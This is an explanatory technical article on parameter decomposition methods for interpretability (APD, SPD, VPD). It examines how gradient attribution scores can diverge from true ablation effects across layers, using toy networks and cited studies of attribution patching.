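# Gradient scale across layers in parameter decomposition methods for interpretability

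## Splitting a network's weights into components

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network combines its input with a long list of numbers, called weights, according to fixed rules. A parameter decomposition method splits that list into a sum of simpler lists, in the hope that each contains a single mechanism, such as a stored fact or one step of a calculation. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and later at Goodfire, an interpretability company, have published three main methods of this kind: Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) and adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). All three need to identify which parts of the network matter on a given input. APD, the oldest, does this with gradients,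 which can be far larger in one layer than in another, so the size of a layer's gradients could affect which mechanisms the method finds.

### Weights, layers, gradients and ablation

A network multiplies signals by numbers called weights, which are arranged in matrices. A layer is one stage of the computation, typically one or two matrices and a simple nonlinear function, and its output becomes the next layer's input. The numbers that pass between layers are called activations. The smallest two-layer network has one weight per layer and no nonlinearity. With $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$, the first layer turns an input of $x = 1$ into 10, and the second layer turns that into the output $y = w_2 w_1 x = 1$.

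The gradient of the output with respect to a weight is the rate at which the output changes when only that weight changes. For $w_1$ it is $w_2 x = 0.1$, so raising $w_1$ from 10 to 11 increases the output from 1 to 1.1. For $w_2$ it is $w_1 x = 10$, so raising $w_2$ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the output from 1 to 2. Gradient scale is the size of these gradients for a whole layer, and here it is a hundred times larger in the second layer than in the first.

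Ablation means removing part of the network, or scaling it down, and then running the network. Setting either $w_1$ or $w_2$ to zero takes the output from 1 to 0, and halving either one takes it to 0.5. The ablations have identical effects even though the two gradients differ a hundredfold. The example is extreme, but it shows that a gradient alone is a poor measure of importance because the size of the weight matters as well.

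The weights of this toy network form a vector with two entries, (10, 0.1). For a real network, researchers flatten all the weight matrices and join them into one long vector. A parameter component is another vector in the same space, and the components of a decomposition must add up to the vector of the target network, the trained network under study. Here, (10, 0) and (0, 0.1) add up to the target vector, as do (4, 0.1) and (6, 0) and infinitely many other sets. A component can have non-zero entries in more than one layer, as (4, 0.1) does.

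SPD and VPD use a smaller unit, the subcomponent, which is a rank-one matrix within a single weight matrix. It is the outer product of two vectors, $U$ and $V$. If $U = (1, 2)$ and $V = (3, 4)$, the subcomponent has rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Applying it to an activation vector multiplies $U$ by the dot product of the activations with $V$. For the activations (1, 0), the dot product is 3 and the output is (3, 6). For (4, −3), the dot product and the output are both zero, so ablating the subcomponent on that input would change nothing. A subcomponent is equivalent to a parameter component that is zero in every other matrix, and several subcomponents can add up to a larger component that spans several ranks or layers.

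### Why weights and not activations

Before these methods, much interpretability work decomposed activations. The best-known tool for this, the sparse autoencoder, learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* likens this to studying a program through its runtime variables without looking at its source code. One practical problem is that larger dictionaries keep producing finer features and do not settle on a final set. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), which introduced APD, gives a thought experiment about a layer that applies one linear map. A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a layer's output from its input, can keep improving its score on that layer by adding more specialised features, although the layer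 performs only one operation. Components that have to sum to the weights cannot improve in this way, and the best decomposition is a single component containing the map. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), the VPD paper, adds that activation methods describe the network with functions of a different form from its own. This makes it hard to turn an explanation into a precise edit of the weights, or to predict what the network will do on a different kind of data.

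The two approaches still have a good deal in common. Both look for a description that uses few objects at a time, but they describe different things. When Filan (2025) suggested in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that APD was almost a sparse autoencoder for the network itself, Lee Sharkey, who co-authored all three methods, granted the similarity.

Studying single neurons would be simpler, but the case for parameter decomposition assumes that mechanisms do not generally line up with neurons, attention heads or layers. That assumption is now in dispute. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. It also reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks it will be hard to guarantee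 that such interpretations give a complete picture of what a neuron does.

### Three criteria for a decomposition

Since infinitely many sets of vectors sum to the same weights, a method needs grounds for preferring one set. Braun and colleagues set out three:

- **Faithfulness.** The components sum to the weights of the target network: $\theta^* = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c$, where $\theta^*$ is the network's parameter vector and $P_1, \dots, P_C$ are the components.
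- **Minimality.** As few components as possible suffice to reproduce the network's behaviour on any one input.
- **Simplicity.** Each component involves as little computational machinery as possible. The measure is the sum of the ranks of its matrices over all layers, where the rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it.

All three requirements are needed to rule out useless decompositions. Without simplicity, the whole network could count as a single component, which would be faithful and minimal. Without minimality, one could split every matrix into its individual entries, which are simple and sum to the original weights, but many of them would be used on every input. Without faithfulness, the components could reproduce the network's behaviour through a different calculation, because different weights can produce the same outputs.

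Minimality and simplicity conflict, so Braun and colleagues weigh them by counting bits. Their description of what the network does on one input uses $\log_2 C$ bits to name each active component, where $C$ is the total number of components, plus $\alpha$ bits for each rank of that component. The researcher chooses $\alpha$. With 1,024 components, each name takes 10 bits. Two rank-one pieces that are always active together take $20 + 2\alpha$ bits as separate components but only $10 + 2\alpha$ as one, so merging them shortens the description. If the two pieces are active on different inputs, merging them lengthens the description of each such input from $10 + \alpha$ to $10 + 2\alpha$ bits, so it is better to keep them separate. At $\alpha = 0$ everything merges back into the original network, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit every component ends up with rank one.

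This calculation defines "merged" and "split" precisely, at least in the ideal case. It depends on knowing which components the network uses on each input. A method that gets this wrong can merge the wrong pieces or leave related ones split.

### Which components are in use

A network uses different mechanisms on different inputs. Braun and colleagues imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in one mechanism, which may be spread over many neurons in several layers. When the network uses this fact, changing the weights along the mechanism's direction in parameter space changes the output. On all other inputs, ablating that direction completely should make no difference.

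Bushnaq and colleagues, in the VPD paper, give reasons to expect much of a network to be idle at any moment. Some weights have directions orthogonal to the current activations, as in the example of (4, −3) above, and ReLU units output zero whenever their input is negative. In the small language model they decomposed, on average about 205 of the roughly 10,000 live subcomponents were needed at each position in the text.

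However, "idle" needs a careful definition, because a decomposition can be worthless even if removing all its supposedly idle components together leaves the output unchanged. Braun and colleagues describe an example. Its components are a set of expert networks, each good at one task and unrelated to the inner workings of the target network, plus one component equal to the target's weights minus the sum of the experts. The components sum to the target's weights, and on each input a single expert is enough to produce the output, yet the decomposition contains no information about how the target network works.

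A stricter rule fixes this by requiring the output to be preserved when idle components are ablated in any combination and to any degree. The fake decomposition fails this rule because bringing back one or two unrelated experts generally wrecks the output. The rule also counts both components of a cancelling pair as in use. If one adds 5 to the output and the other subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output. The VPD paper makes this rule a fourth criterion, called mechanistic faithfulness.

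Nobody can check the rule exhaustively. Braun and colleagues trained 200 components for one of their toy networks, which gives $2^{200}$ subsets, or about $10^{60}$. Each subset would need its own run of the network for every input, and partial ablations would add more runs. Every method therefore has to estimate which components are in use.

The estimate matters even more because it affects training. APD trains the selected components to reproduce the target network's output on a given input without the other components. Sharkey explained to Filan that these updates should raise the selected components' scores on that input. A component that the estimate wrongly leaves out doesn't get these updates. A consistent error in the estimate could therefore change what the components become, which is worse than mislabeling correct components.

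### From APD to VPD

Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Lee Sharkey introduced APD in January 2025. It uses the gradient of the output to estimate the effect of removing each component and keeps only those with the largest estimated effects.

In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced SPD in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, giving three reasons to replace APD. Each APD component takes up as much memory as the entire target network. APD recovers the right mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings, including the number of components to keep, which researchers would not usually know in advance for a realistic network. And the gradient attributions APD uses to rank its components are often poor approximations of what each component contributes. SPD instead trains small auxiliary networks to predict how far each subcomponent can be ablated on a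 given input, and tests the predictions with random ablations. In November 2025, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* extended SPD to small transformers and to part of GPT-2-small.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey developed VPD with Oliver Clive-Griffin, Bart Bussmann, Nathan Hu, Michael Ivanitskiy and Linda Linsefors. Goodfire put their paper online on 5 May 2026, and it appeared on arXiv in October. VPD keeps the learned predictions and the random ablations, and adds a search for the combinations of ablations that damage the output most.

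Only APD selects components by gradient attribution, although people often describe the whole family as relying on it. SPD and VPD use gradients to train their components, and VPD also uses them to search for damaging ablations, but neither uses a gradient score to decide which subcomponents count as in use. Gradient scale could therefore affect that choice directly in APD, but only through training in SPD and VPD.

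Such an effect could take several forms. A decomposition could miss a mechanism, so that no component carries it, merge two mechanisms into one component, or split a mechanism that belongs in one component across several. Braun and colleagues found some merging and splitting in their toy networks, but this alone doesn't show that gradients were the cause. It is still unclear whether mechanisms in one of two layers get missed, merged or split when the layers have very different gradient scales.

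## How APD scores a component, and where the score departs from ablation

Braun and colleagues rank APD's components by a gradient-based estimate of the effect of ablating each one. The estimate is exact in some simple networks, but it can be a thousand times too small where an output has levelled off and barely responds to small changes in the weights.

### From gradients to a score

Let $f_o(x, \theta)$ be output number $o$ of a network with weights $\theta$ on the input $x$. Ablating component $P_c$ moves the weights from $\theta^*$ to $\theta^* - P_c$, so its true effect on that output is

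$$\Delta_{c,o}(x) = f_o(x, \theta^*) - f_o(x, \theta^* - P_c).$$

If the output were a straight-line function of the weights, this would equal the gradient times the change in each weight, added up over all the weights:

$$\Delta_{c,o}(x) \approx \hat\Delta_{c,o}(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} P_{c,n} \, \frac{\partial f_o}{\partial \theta_n}(x, \theta^*).$$

Here $n$ runs over all $N$ weights in all layers. The sum, $\hat\Delta_{c,o}(x)$, is the component's gradient attribution for output $o$. It is a first-order estimate, so it leaves out every term involving squares or products of the weight changes.

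A network usually has several outputs, but APD needs one score per component. Braun and colleagues take the root mean square over the $d_L$ outputs:

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Delta_{c,1}(x)^2 + \dots + \hat\Delta_{c,d_L}(x)^2}{d_L}}.$$

If a component's estimated effects on two outputs are 3 and −4, its score is $\sqrt{(9+16)/2}$, or about 3.5. Squaring prevents opposite effects on different outputs from cancelling. Layers' contributions to a single output can still cancel because they are summed before squaring, so +2 from one layer and −2 from another add up to zero.

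The formula divides only by $d_L$, which is the same for every component. It doesn't normalise by layer, so the raw gradients of all layers go into one sum. It doesn't normalise by output either, so an output that changes ten times as much as another contributes a hundred times as much to the sum of squares, even if the two matter equally to the network's task.

A layer with larger gradients does not always get higher scores, because its components may be smaller. In the two-weight network with $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$, the gradients are 0.1 and 10. The component (10, 0) scores $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ and the component (0, 0.1) scores $10 \times 0.1 = 1$. Both scores match the true effect of ablation.

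The match fails for a component that spans both layers. The component (4, 0.1) scores $0.4 + 1 = 1.4$, but ablating it takes the output from 1 to 0, a change of 1. The error arises because the output is a product of the two weights, and the first-order sum counts twice the part that depends on both changes, $4 \times 0.1 = 0.4$. So even in a network with no nonlinearity, the score can be wrong when a component covers more than one layer, and APD allows such components by design.

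To get the gradients, APD runs the network forwards once and then backwards once for each output, computing that output's gradient with respect to every weight. Braun and colleagues' toy network with 100 outputs therefore needs 100 backward passes per input, although they suggest that random combinations of outputs might reduce this to one. Scoring a component then takes only multiplication and addition. Ablating the toy network's 130 components one at a time would take 130 forward passes, which is not much more. APD saves more computation on combinations of ablations, because under the straight-line assumption the effect of removing several components is the sum of their separate effects.

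### The score of a rank-one piece

The formula becomes simpler when a component is a single rank-one matrix $uv^\top$ in one layer. Suppose the layer multiplies the incoming activations $a$ by its weight matrix $W$ to give $h = Wa$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output with respect to $h$, which the backward pass delivers to the layer. The gradient with respect to the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is then $g_i a_j$, and the attribution is

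$$\sum_{i,j} g_i a_j u_i v_j = (g \cdot u)(v \cdot a).$$

The first factor, $g \cdot u$, measures how much the output responds, to first order, when $h$ moves along $u$. The second, $v \cdot a$, measures how strongly the incoming activations $a$ point along $v$. For example, if $u = (1, 2)$, $v = (3, 4)$, $a = (1, 0)$ and $g = (0.5, -0.1)$, the first factor is $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$, the second is 3, and the attribution is 0.9. With several outputs, $v \cdot a$ is the same for all of them, so the score is $|v \cdot a|$ times the root mean square of $g \cdot u$ over the outputs.

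A layer's scale can therefore affect the score through the activations from earlier layers and the gradients from later ones. Braun and colleagues expect the $v$ vectors of trained components to align with the directions in which activations occur, and the $u$ vectors to align with the directions that affect the output.

If $v \cdot a = 0$, the piece contributes nothing to $h$ on that input, so removing it by itself leaves the output unchanged. If $g \cdot u = 0$, the output is insensitive to a very small movement along $u$, but removing the piece may be a large movement and may still change the output.

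### Top-k and batch top-k

The simplest version of APD, top-k selection, ranks the components on each input by $A_c(x)$ and keeps the $k$ highest. It then trains the sum of those components to reproduce the target network's output.

A fixed $k$ is the right number of components for few inputs. In the one-layer toy network that Braun and colleagues decomposed, each of 100 input features is non-zero with probability 0.01. On average one feature is active, but about 37% of inputs have none, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more. With $k = 1$, APD would keep the right number of components only on the inputs with exactly one active feature.

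Braun and colleagues therefore use batch top-k, a technique from work on sparse autoencoders. It pools the scores for all components on all inputs in a batch and keeps the highest, so one input can get five components and another none. For the toy network they keep an average of 1.28 components per input with batches of 2,048 inputs, so APD keeps $1.28 \times 2{,}048 \approx 2{,}621$ entries from a pool of about 266,000. (In a separate analysis they give the batch size as 256, which would mean keeping about 328 entries.)

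Braun and colleagues chose 1.28 so that a batch would almost never contain more active features than places. But an average batch of 2,048 inputs has about 2,048 active features, which leaves more than 500 places for components that no feature needs. They found that APD used these extra places to split the calculation for some features over several components. When they lowered the quota to 1, fewer features were split this way, but more components carried the whole calculation for two features. The quota can therefore push APD towards splitting or merging, whatever the gradients are.

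Sharing a quota also means that one input's scores affect how many components another input gets. Suppose two inputs share two places. The two highest scores are 5 and 3 on the first input, and 1 and 0.1 on the second. Batch top-k gives both places to the first input, so the second gets no components, even if the one that scored 1 accounts for its whole output. APD compares absolute scores, without dividing each by the size of the output on that input.

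The harm depends on whether the same mechanism is repeatedly left out. One of Braun and colleagues' toy networks has 40 features, each active with probability 0.05, so an average input has two active features. They set the quota at one component per input, which left out about half of the active features. APD still recovered the directions of the network's weight columns almost perfectly, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.996. A likely reason is that every feature in that network takes random values from 0 to 1, so each one scores high on some inputs and is trained on those. A mechanism that scored low on every input would not get this training.

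### Penalising the scores directly

Braun and colleagues also describe a version of APD with no selection step. It adds a penalty to the training loss for every component on every input,

$$\sum_{c=1}^{C} |A_c(x)|^{p}, \qquad p \le 1,$$

and training then pushes attributions towards zero. With $p$ below 1, the penalty favours a few large attributions over many small ones. At $p = 0.5$, one attribution of 1 costs 1, but two of 0.5 cost about 1.41 together.

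This $L_p$ version has the advantage of not needing a quota, but unlike top-k selection, it depends on the overall scale of the scores. If every score on every input becomes ten times larger, top-k selection keeps the same components because their order is unchanged, while the $L_p$ penalty becomes $10^p$ times larger and gains weight relative to the other terms in the loss. Within a single input, the penalty is also larger for a component with a large attribution than for one with a small attribution, although both may be necessary.

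The $L_p$ version did not work as well in early trials, "for unknown reasons", and Braun and colleagues did not explore it thoroughly. Its sensitivity to scale is one possible explanation, which they did not test.

### When a small gradient goes with a large effect

The score differs most from the effect of real ablation when an output saturates. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, is steep near $z = 0$ and almost flat when $z$ is large.

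Take a network with an input of 1 and two outputs, $\sigma(10)$ and $\sigma(1)$, which come from weights of 10 and 1. Give each weight its own component. The slope of the sigmoid at 10 is about 0.000045, so the first component's attribution is $10 \times 0.000045 \approx 0.00045$. The slope at 1 is about 0.197, and so is the second component's attribution. Real ablation sets the number inside the sigmoid to zero, where the output is 0.5:

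| Component | Gradient attribution | Output before ablation | Output after ablation | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 10 | 0.00045 | 0.99995 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Weight of 1 | 0.197 | 0.731 | 0.5 | 0.23 |

Taking the root mean square over the two outputs divides all the attributions and effects by $\sqrt{2}$ and leaves their order unchanged. The component with the larger effect has a score more than 400 times smaller than the other's, so with $k = 1$ APD keeps the wrong one. The first output is then 0.5 instead of almost 1. Keeping the one with the larger effect would have left an error of only 0.23, in the second output.

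In the two-weight linear network, the weight with the small gradient was large, and the product of the two was correct. Here the gradient is small because the sigmoid is flat, and multiplying it by a weight of 10 does not compensate. Small gradients are therefore a more serious problem when they come from saturation than when they come from the relative sizes of the weights.

The ReLU units in the APD experiments have zero gradient for any negative input. If one component adds 2 to a unit's input and another subtracts 3, the total is −1, so the unit is off and both components score zero. Removing the first component changes nothing, but removing the second raises the input to 2 and switches the unit on. APD can therefore give a score of zero to a component that keeps a unit off, even though the component counts as in use under the strict rule about ablation in any combination.

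Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, deals with flat regions by measuring the gradient at many points along the way from the full network to the ablated one. For a single component, the exact version is

$$\Delta_{c,o}(x) = \int_0^1 \sum_{n=1}^{N} P_{c,n} \, \frac{\partial f_o}{\partial \theta_n}(x, \theta^* - tP_c) \, dt.$$

The component is fully present at $t = 0$ and gone at $t = 1$. For the saturated output above, gradients at ten evenly spaced points give an estimate of 0.500, which is correct to three decimal places.

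Each component has its own path, so using ten points per path for 130 components and 100 outputs would take 130,000 backward passes per input. Ablating the components one at a time would take 130 forward passes. Shrinking all the weights together along one shared path would take 1,000 backward passes, but this measures a different quantity, because every other component is disappearing at the same time.

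### Tests on language models

Most of the evidence on how well gradient attributions match real interventions comes from attribution patching, a related technique that approximates activation patching. In activation patching, researchers replace one part's activation with its value on a contrasting prompt and measure how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change as the gradient times the difference between the two activations. APD's formula has the same form but uses weights instead of activations, and zero instead of the value from another prompt, so the results below apply to APD by analogy.

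Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind did the first systematic study, *AtP* (2024). They tested Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters and found two common ways in which attribution patching misses important parts. One is saturation in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions in the text. Attention uses a softmax, which turns a list of scores into weights that sum to one. When one weight is already close to 1, the softmax is nearly flat, like the sigmoid at 10.

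The other is cancellation. A part can affect the output both directly and through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the true total is 0.1. If an estimate makes the indirect effect 10% too large, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, which is ten times too small.

The improved method, AtP\*, addresses both saturation and cancellation. For saturation, it recomputes the softmax exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking a layer removes some of the indirect effect, so the direct and indirect effects no longer cancel in every estimate.

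Attribution patching beat every other low-compute method that Kramár and colleagues tried, although in one test it ranked many important parts of the attention mechanism far too low. With the two fixes, it missed only a small minority of the important parts. But the researchers used it in a more forgiving setting than APD does. They used the scores as a first filter, then checked the leading candidates with real patching, which exposes parts that scored too high. They also found that cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces it. APD selects components separately for each input and trains them without checking them one by one. Kramár and colleagues also expect gradients to work best for small parts such as single neurons, because large parts respond less linearly, and an APD component can span every layer.

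Attribution patching had much larger errors in some later tests. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared it with real patching on eight language models. The models read about two people and had to name the one who receives something, a task called indirect object identification. For the MLP layer outputs in GPT-2 Large, the estimated effects had almost no correlation with the real ones (0.006).

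Their alternative, relevance patching, raised the correlation to 0.956 with the same number of passes. It replaces ordinary gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing an output back through a network. For example, it holds constant the attention weights and the factor by which a normalisation layer rescales its input. For GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, it replaces the local slope with the ratio of the unit's output to its input. Multiplying that ratio by the input gives the exact change in the unit's output when the input drops to zero, which is close to what APD's score is meant to estimate. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. The GELU rule would not help with the ReLU example above, because the ratio for a ReLU that is off is zero, the same as its gradient.

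In models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, Zhang and Wang (2026, *When Attribution Patching Lies*) found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and little from the curvature of the patched part. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with local curvature made them far worse.

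They then added the second-order term for the whole network, in either one step or several along the path. The table shows some of their results. Each figure is the average error on the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
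| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |

Integrated gradients and the five-step correction perform about equally well. They remove most of the error on two of the tasks but barely reduce it on factual recall. The one-step correction more than doubles the error on Pythia-410M, where the patches are too large for a correction that uses information from only one point. The same weakness appears with the saturated sigmoid. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate from 0.00045 to about 0.0027, still far below 0.50, because all of the curve's derivatives are tiny at the starting point.

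The error also varied by layer, which matters for a method that compares scores across layers. In Pythia-410M, the largest errors were concentrated in layers 11 to 15, which contribute most to this task. Correcting the estimates reduced the error by 56–67% for neurons measured before their nonlinearity, but by only 2–7% for neurons measured after it, where the response was already close to linear. If the same holds for weights, APD's scores should be more reliable for a matrix that follows a nonlinearity than for one that feeds into it. The scores that APD compares across matrices could then differ in accuracy as well as size.

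These errors also change rankings, which are all that top-k selection uses. In GPT-2, one attention head (a unit that moves information between positions) had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The known circuit for the task has 20 heads, so keeping the top 20 by attribution patching would have left this head out. The one-step correction moved it up to 12th. Overall, attribution patching still found 95% of the heads in the true top 20.

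Whether such errors average out is a separate question that matters for training. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that they often do not. In a GPT-2 example, four parts accounted for 80% of the total error, and each part's error tended to recur from one prompt to the next. On a single prompt, the errors of many parts also had the same sign.

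This regularity makes the errors easier to correct. Zhang and colleagues measured a small sample of parts exactly and used the errors they found to adjust the estimates for the rest. On a single prompt, this cut the error in Gemma-2-9B by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to check the highest-scoring parts. For average effects over many factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error by 75–79%. A similar step could in principle work for APD, with exact ablations of a few components in each batch. Without one, an error that recurs across inputs would favour the same components throughout training.

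### From a wrong score to a wrong component

APD was very sensitive to its settings, and Braun and colleagues name its use of first-order attributions as one possible reason. They suggest replacing these with integrated gradients, learned masks for each component on each input, or another attribution method. SPD later adopted the idea of learning what can be ablated.

In the experiments on MLP networks, Braun and colleagues also trained the selected components to reproduce some of the target network's internal activations, partly because they knew the attributions were imperfect. This safeguard makes it harder for the wrong components to produce the right output by a different route, but it does not change which components APD selects.

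In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that systematic errors in APD's attribution scores systematically bias its training updates, because APD trains the wrong components to compute what the right ones should.

This could happen with the two sigmoid outputs. The components start as (10, 0) and (0, 1), and APD keeps only the second. The first output is then 0.5 when it should be almost 1, and training can correct this only by changing the second component. That component might grow to (3, 1), which raises the first output to 0.95. The components must still add up to (10, 1), so the first shrinks to (7, 0). The weight behind the first output is now split between the two components, and the second combines parts of two mechanisms. The mistake persists because the second component still has by far the higher score.

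Top-k selection makes it harder to recover from such a mistake, because the components that APD left out get no training signal from the reconstructed output. Bushnaq and colleagues add that a small change in the scores can switch a component in or out, which tends to make training unstable.

The argument is plausible, but the comparison between APD and SPD does not test it separately. Bushnaq and colleagues offer it as one of four likely reasons for SPD's greater robustness, and they changed all four things at once. The other three are that SPD needs no quota, that its training signals reach almost every subcomponent, and that it drops the penalty on complicated components, a penalty that also made them shrink. They also believe that APD wrongly split one matrix of a toy network into about 100 components when it should have been a single one, and they attribute that error to a badly chosen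 $k$ rather than to the gradients.

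## When unequal gradients between layers change the scores

APD multiplies gradients by weights, so a layer with large gradients does not get higher scores if its weights are correspondingly small. The scores can still be misleading, but more because of how the layers connect than because of the size of their gradients. Both points follow from APD's formula, and Braun and colleagues did not test them in experiments.

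### Rescaling a network without changing its function

Take the network $f = w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$ with an input of $x = 1$, and compare two settings of its weights:

| Weights | Output | Gradient for $w_1$ | Gradient for $w_2$ | Gradient × weight in each layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 3$ | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 and 6 |
| $w_1 = 20$, $w_2 = 0.3$ | 6 | 0.3 | 20 | 6 and 6 |

Both settings give the same output for every input, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, as in $\mathrm{ReLU}(10z) = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. The change from one setting to the other is a function-preserving rescaling, which multiplies one layer's weights by a positive number and divides another's by the same number. The first layer's gradient is 1.5 times larger than the second's before the rescaling, but the second's is about 67 times larger afterward.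 The product of gradient and weight is 6 for both layers in both settings.

*Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proves the general result for neighbouring layers of a ReLU network without biases. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant leaves the function unchanged, so the sum of gradient times weight is the same for both layers. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) points out that the symmetry exists at every hidden neuron, so one can also rescale a single neuron's incoming and outgoing weights in this way without changing the rest of the layer.

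The same argument applies to a whole APD decomposition. Suppose a rescaling multiplies layer $l$ by $\alpha$ and divides layer $l+1$ by $\alpha$. Rescaling the matching parts of every component in the same way gives components that sum to the new weights. Each layer's gradient changes by the inverse of the factor applied to its weights, so every component keeps the same attribution for every output on every input, and top-k selection picks the same components. An equivalent decomposition therefore exists however unequal the gradients become. APD's training may not find it, because some of the training losses change under rescaling.

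Unequal gradients are easy to produce. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) explains that in a deep linear or ReLU network, the size of one layer's gradient depends on the product of the sizes of the other layers' matrices. One unusually large matrix therefore increases the gradients of every layer except its own.

### What each layer's scores add up to

Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions gives the total that is divided among each layer's components. A function is homogeneous of degree $s$ if multiplying its input by any positive number $t$ multiplies its output by $t^s$. The derivative of such a function in the direction of its own input equals $s$ times its output, which is the form of the theorem given in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026).

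A chain of ReLU layers without biases is homogeneous of degree one in each weight matrix. If one matrix doubles and the others stay fixed, the output doubles. Write $\langle A, B\rangle$ for the sum of the products of matching entries in two matrices. Then, for every layer $l$ and every output $o$,

$$\Big\langle W_l, \frac{\partial f_o}{\partial W_l}\Big\rangle = f_o(x).$$

*Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning* (2019) proves a layer-by-layer version of this kind. Since APD's components add up to the weights, the parts of their attributions that come from layer $l$ must add up to $f_o(x)$ as well:

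$$\sum_{c=1}^{C} \Big\langle P_{c,l}, \frac{\partial f_o}{\partial W_l}\Big\rangle = f_o(x).$$

In a ten-layer chain with an output of 6, each of the ten layers has a total of 6 to divide among its components, whatever the size of its gradients. So large gradients alone cannot make APD favour one layer over another. (During training the components only approximately add up to the weights, so the totals are approximate too.)

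Each layer's total is a sum of signed numbers, but APD ranks components by magnitude. One layer might divide its total of 6 into 3 and 3, and another into 20 and −14. The second layer's components would get much higher scores. If that layer is the last one, the higher scores are correct, because the output depends linearly on the last layer's weights and removing the component worth 20 lowers the output by 20.

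### Biases, residual connections and smooth activations

Few networks in use are plain ReLU chains, and each departure from that form changes the totals.

A bias is a constant that a layer adds to a unit's input. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, give a formula for networks with biases. For a single output it reads

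$$\Big\langle W_l, \frac{\partial f_o}{\partial W_l}\Big\rangle + \sum_{i=l}^{L} \Big\langle b_i, \frac{\partial f_o}{\partial b_i}\Big\rangle = f_o(x),$$

where $b_i$ is the vector of biases in layer $i$ and $L$ is the number of layers. A layer's weights now account for the output minus the contributions of all biases in that layer and in later ones. The totals can therefore differ between layers, and whether this misleads APD depends on the sign of the bias. In the network $f = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x + b) + 4$ with $x = 1$, the weights 2 and 3 get these scores:

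| Bias $b$ | Output | Score of first weight | True effect | Score of second weight | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| −1 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With the positive bias, the second weight scores higher because it matters more, since it also carries the first layer's bias to the output. With the negative bias, ablating either weight has the same effect, but the first weight scores twice as high. Ablating the first weight takes the unit's input from 1 to −1. ReLU stops the unit's output at zero, but the gradient estimate extends the decrease linearly below zero. A negative bias is useful in a network that has to suppress small interfering signals. In the smallest of Braun and colleagues' toy networks, a learned ReLU threshold suppresses such signals.

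APD does not score biases. Braun and colleagues put all of them into one component that is active on every input, so the biases never compete with other components for a place in the quota.

A residual connection carries a block's input past the block and adds it to the block's output. The matrices inside the block account only for what the block adds. If the input is 1 and the block adds 6, the output is 7, but each matrix inside the block has a total of 6. Matrices within one simple ReLU block still have equal totals. Consistent with this, *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) shows that a residual block has the same conservation laws (quantities that stay fixed during idealised training) as the block without its residual connection. Matrices in different blocks can have different totals, as they should if one block contributes more to the output.

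One of Braun and colleagues' toy networks has this structure, with a single MLP of 50 neurons next to a residual connection. When they set input 42 to 1, output 42 was about 1.6. The residual path supplies 1 of this because the network reads each input in and out along the same unit-length direction. The MLP supplies the remaining 0.6, so the components' attributions for that output must add up to about 0.6 in each of the MLP's two matrices.

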